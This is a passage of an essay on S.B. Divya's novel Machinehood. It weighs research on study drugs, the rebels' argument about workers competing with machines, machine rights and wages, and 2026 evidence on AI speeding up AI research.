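A test closer to student life also found no clear benefit. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 healthy students study four short texts for 35 minutes and sit a 60-question exam a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, differences small enough to be due to chance, and the pass rates didn't differ significantly either. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also tested only a single dose, in an exam that didn't count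 toward anyone's degree.

*Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a 2025 review, reports the greatest improvements among people who started from a low level, which suggests that stimulants help weaker performers and not everyone. Another 2025 review, *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, describes research in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. On that evidence, today's stimulants might do more for a bored bot-nanny than for a biologist like Nithya, who has to solve hard problems.

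Demand has grown anyway. *Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to think better, up from 5 per cent in 2015. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 review, reports that online shipments of modafinil to Oxford, Cambridge and two London universities may double at exam time. If so, students' demand for the drug comes at least partly from the pressure they are under, even though the evidence that it will help them is weak.

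## The argument that competing with machines defeats itself

Students who buy modafinil at exam time are competing with each other. The Machinehood is concerned with a harder contest, in which people compete with machines that designers can keep improving. In the *Machinehood Manifesto*, the rebels describe humanity as "trapped in a vicious cycle of self-destructive progress".

### The cycle, with numbers

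The rebels spread their reasoning over several passages, but it comes to this:

1. People must match machines at work in order to earn a living.
2. Pills and mech suits let them do so for a while, but damage their bodies.
3. Each human gain pushes designers to build faster, stronger and smarter machines.
4. The new machines cancel the gain, and the damage stays.

The rebels admit that biotechnology "has saved humanity up to now" by letting people keep their worth, both to themselves and to the oligarchy. But they don't think even enhanced people can keep up with machines forever. They also think trying to keep up dulls empathy, because people have to ignore their natural feelings for the machines around them.

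To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a worker packs 10 parcels an hour and a bot packs 12. Anyone can hire a bot for $12 an hour, so clients won't pay a person more than $1 a parcel. The worker takes a pill and packs 13 an hour. A designer then releases a bot that packs 15 an hour for the same $12, and the price of packing a parcel falls to 80 cents.

| Stage | Worker's parcels per hour | Bot's parcels per hour | Price per parcel | Worker's hourly pay |
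|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pill | 10 | 12 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| With the pill | 13 | 12 | $1.00 | $13.00 |
| After the new bot | 13 | 15 | $0.80 | $10.40 |
| If the worker gives up the pill | 10 | 15 | $0.80 | $8.00 |

The new bot puts the worker two parcels an hour behind again, as she was at the start. She earns 40 cents an hour more than she did then, and she has to pay for the pill out of that. Yet she can't afford to give up the pill, because without it she would earn only $8.

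The rebels leave out the benefit to customers, and the worker is a customer too. Packing has become a fifth cheaper, and if enough other things get cheaper in the same way, her $10.40 will buy more than her original $10 did. That may be how Nithya can live among remarkable technology and still worry about running the dishwasher.

### Whether workers have to beat machines

The claim that people must match machines to get paid is too strong. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, someone who is worse than a rival at everything can still earn money by specialising in the work where the rival's lead is smallest.

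Suppose the new bot can either pack 15 parcels or settle 6 customer complaints in an hour. Without a pill, the worker can pack 10 parcels or settle 5 complaints. The bot is faster at both jobs, but it could pack 2.5 parcels in the time it takes to settle a complaint, compared with 2 for the worker. The client therefore does best by giving the packing to the bot and the complaints to the worker. The bot would need 50 minutes to settle five complaints, which would cost $10, so the client can pay her up to $10 an hour. At that rate, she makes $2 an hour more than she would by packing, and almost as much as she made with the pill.

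This doesn't guarantee her a living wage. If the price of hiring a bot falls to $3 an hour, her five complaints are worth only $2.50, however well she handles them, and she still has to eat and take her daily protective doses.

Several of Divya's characters earn money without outworking a bot. The coffee vendor in Chennai is slower than the vendor-bot but understands a foreign customer better, and clients hire Welga partly because she can get hurt. Bot-nannies don't have to outwork a bot either, though their jobs show how dull the work left to people can be. The rebels would have a stronger argument if they said that people must match machines to earn a decent living from work that machines do cheaply.

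### What makes the machines better

The rebels say that enhanced workers lead to better machines in two ways. Sometimes designers respond to human gains by building something better, and sometimes the people who take pills improve the machines they work beside.

The AI industry of 2026 shows little sign of provocation, and its companies mostly measure themselves against each other. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models improved alongside those of its rival OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms, the methods that get more out of the same computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), this progress is why most of the company's 2026 models needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*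 estimates that, in general, the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Faster parcel packers do not improve algorithms or computing power. They could even give a client less reason to buy a new bot, since replacing fast workers saves less money than replacing slow ones.

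The rebels' other account is much stronger if AI takes the place of the pill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, ran a pilot experiment that gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a single task, but it is the kind that AI researchers do.

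Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR concluded that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

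Cotra argues that the researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. They need computing power to test their ideas, and that doesn't grow just because they think faster. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase.

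Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI, while METR put the share at 80 per cent. Tadepalli's lower figure accounts for the extra computing power that a company has good reason to buy for experiments when its researchers speed up.

Even on the lower figure, enhanced workers are helping to drive machine progress. But these workers are AI researchers, and the machines themselves enhance them. If the same is true in 2095, banning zips wouldn't slow machine progress at all, though banning flow might slow the designers a little.

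### What a ban on pills would do

When Wolf interviewed Divya, he compared the race between pill makers and bots to a conventional arms race. The comparison helps show that a ban on pills would work when workers compete only with each other. If every bodyguard gave up zips, clients would still need bodyguards, and no bodyguard would risk nerve damage from the pills. But when workers compete with machines, a ban restricts only the workers. The worker in the example would immediately drop from $10.40 an hour to $8, while the bot kept packing 15 parcels.

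Divya includes this objection in the novel. Fantasy Literature's *Machinehood by S.B. Divya* quotes a prediction from it that "humanity is screwed" if everyone stops taking pills and bots get equal rights.

A fair treaty would have to restrain the designers as well. The Machinehood doesn't ask for that, and one article of its declaration requires people to upgrade any intelligence that lacks the capacity for self-determination. AI companies have begun to discuss limits of their own. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's concern is safety, not jobs, but such a pact would also slow the bots, which a ban on pills can't do.

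### Whether rights for machines would raise wages

The other half of the remedy is to give every intelligence the rights of a person. Wolfe places this demand in the history of robot fiction. He associates the robots of the 1920s with the exploitation of labour and those of the 1950s with the displacement of human workers, and he finds both concerns in *Machinehood*. The rebels connect the two by arguing that people's exploitation of machines also leaves human workers worse off.

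The rebels assert this link without explaining it. They write that people pay machines nothing beyond the cost of maintaining them, and that the resulting "economic equilibrium" means that most humans are "treated like slave labor, too". The missing step is presumably that an owner who doesn't have to pay a bot can hire it out cheaply, which limits what a client will pay a person for the same work.

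By that reasoning, rights for bots could raise human wages. If a free bot demands pay and the cost of hiring it rises from $12 to $18 an hour, packing a parcel costs $1.20 instead of 80 cents. A worker who packs 10 an hour without a pill can then earn $12, which is more than she earned with the pill after the new bot arrived. Her wage rises only because machine work has become more expensive, and everyone who sends a parcel pays 50% more.

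However, workers who depend on machines could lose out. If a bot becomes too expensive to hire, its bot-nanny is out of work too. Nithya might also struggle if she had to pay for the software and household machines she uses.

Opponents of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States often argued that it degraded free workers too. Freed people had families to support and lives outside work, so they had reasons to refuse very low wages. A bot might have no such reasons, because it might want nothing beyond the power and repairs it needs. The declaration also sets no minimum wage for bots.

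The effect on human workers therefore depends on what free machines would choose to do. Cosmic Log raises the question of whether robots should have the right to rest, retire or quit. A right to quit would make machine labour scarcer and help human wages. But the rebels also complain that people deny machines the chance to reproduce and improve themselves. If free bots copied themselves and kept improving, workers would face more competition than before. Someone would also have to write the rules that let a bot decide for itself, and a designer who wanted cheap labour could make the bot love work such as packing parcels.

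If a bot is a person, it deserves freedom even if human workers are worse off as a result, so the case for machine rights doesn't have to depend on wages. But the Machinehood offers rights as a way to end workers' suffering, and that works only if free machines are scarce or expensive.

### Divya on growth and leisure

Divya attributes overwork to the pursuit of growth and productivity, an explanation that requires neither an oligarchy nor a vicious cycle. She told Wolf that the leisure people expected from the automation of the 1910s to 1930s never came, and that they are now busier than ever. She said Henry Ford introduced the 40-hour week so that his employees would have free weekends to consume, and that employers have since eroded it. She argued that as long as people are "chasing growth and productivity", they will use technology to produce more.

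The historical record contradicts part of this. American factory workers commonly worked more than 50 hours a week around 1910. The average across private-sector jobs is now about 34, although that includes many part-timers. Hours fell especially fast in the decades Divya mentioned, partly because the Depression of the 1930s left employers with less work to offer. Since 1950 they have fallen much more slowly, and many households now have two earners, so families may well feel busier.

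Output per hour has risen many times over since 1910, while the working week has shrunk by roughly a third. Americans have taken some of the gains as free time and much more as goods and services, so Divya is right about where most of the gains went.

Union campaigns and legislation, as well as machines, helped shorten the working week. A federal law of 1938 made employers pay extra for overtime, which helped to establish 40 hours as the norm. The gigsters of 2095 work for several clients in a day, so it is hard to see which client would owe them overtime.

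### Polanyi's double movement

Laws on working hours are a classic example of what Karl Polanyi called the double movement, in which markets expand and society resists. In Strange Horizons, Bhatia sees the same pattern throughout the novel's history. He traces the Machinehood's programme to revulsion at a world in which people must destroy their bodies "in the service of our work". He suggests that one response to extreme gig work is to change what it means to be human.

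Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) helps explain that revulsion. It argues that labour is not a real commodity, because nobody is born to be sold. Markets treat it as one anyway, and people suffer until laws or unions protect them. Pills take this further, because workers alter their bodies to suit the buyer.

But the Machinehood's answer is very different from the protections Polanyi had in mind. His argument depends on a distinction between human beings and goods made for sale. Bots are such goods, and the rebels want to abolish the distinction. They would protect people from the market by removing machines from it too, which is an even larger change than the one that broke up the corporations.

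### What people still do better

The rebels reject the idea that humans are special, but they write in the manifesto that machines have overtaken people only in certain specialised cases, and that humans "still do better in generalized contexts and novel environments". That advantage gives people something to sell that a bot can't easily supply.

It already looks narrower in 2026 than Divya expected for 2095. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues compared AI models with skilled people on tasks of different lengths in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). An earlier version of this METR research found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue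 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People keep a clearer lead where success is hard to define. Newsroom America also describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in a task such as choosing a new research direction.

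Divya gives people an advantage over machines in everyday conversation. Her vendor-bot can't grasp that black coffee has no milk in it, but a current chatbot could easily understand this. Present-day models are good at such conversation and weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. The coffee vendor's advantage over the bot would therefore disappear early, while a researcher like Nithya might keep hers for longer.

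Divya suspected that some of this would come early. In 2022 she told Embedded's hosts that personal agents like those in the novel would probably arrive within 30 years, "maybe even much, much sooner", because home assistants were getting so good at understanding speech in context. Four years later, models can handle long pieces of technical work, although they don't speak through implants as Welga's assistant does. Divya also thought the singularity might come in the 2030s or 2040s. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses that term for the point at which he expects machine intelligence to surpass and merge with our own. The novel is set some fifty years after that forecast date, and its machines still haven't reached that point.

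Faster progress supports the rebels' claim that people can't compete with machines forever, but it weakens their case against pills, because workers who fall behind this quickly will soon find that no pill can close the gap.

### How hopeful the ending is

Fantasy Literature's reviewer asks whether the Machinehood offers people a better future or "just the latest form of oppression", and whether the group has any right to force its views on the world even if they are correct. Wolfe finds the conclusion "both suspenseful and ingenious", but "a bit idealistic" given the problems Divya has set up. He doesn't hold this against her, and adds that people might need more idealism these days.

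His reservation is reasonable. Divya describes workers who need pills to earn a living, families who need them to stay healthy and an economy that relies on unpaid machines. A hopeful ending has to deal with all three, but changing people's minds about what counts as a person would settle only whether the machines should be free.
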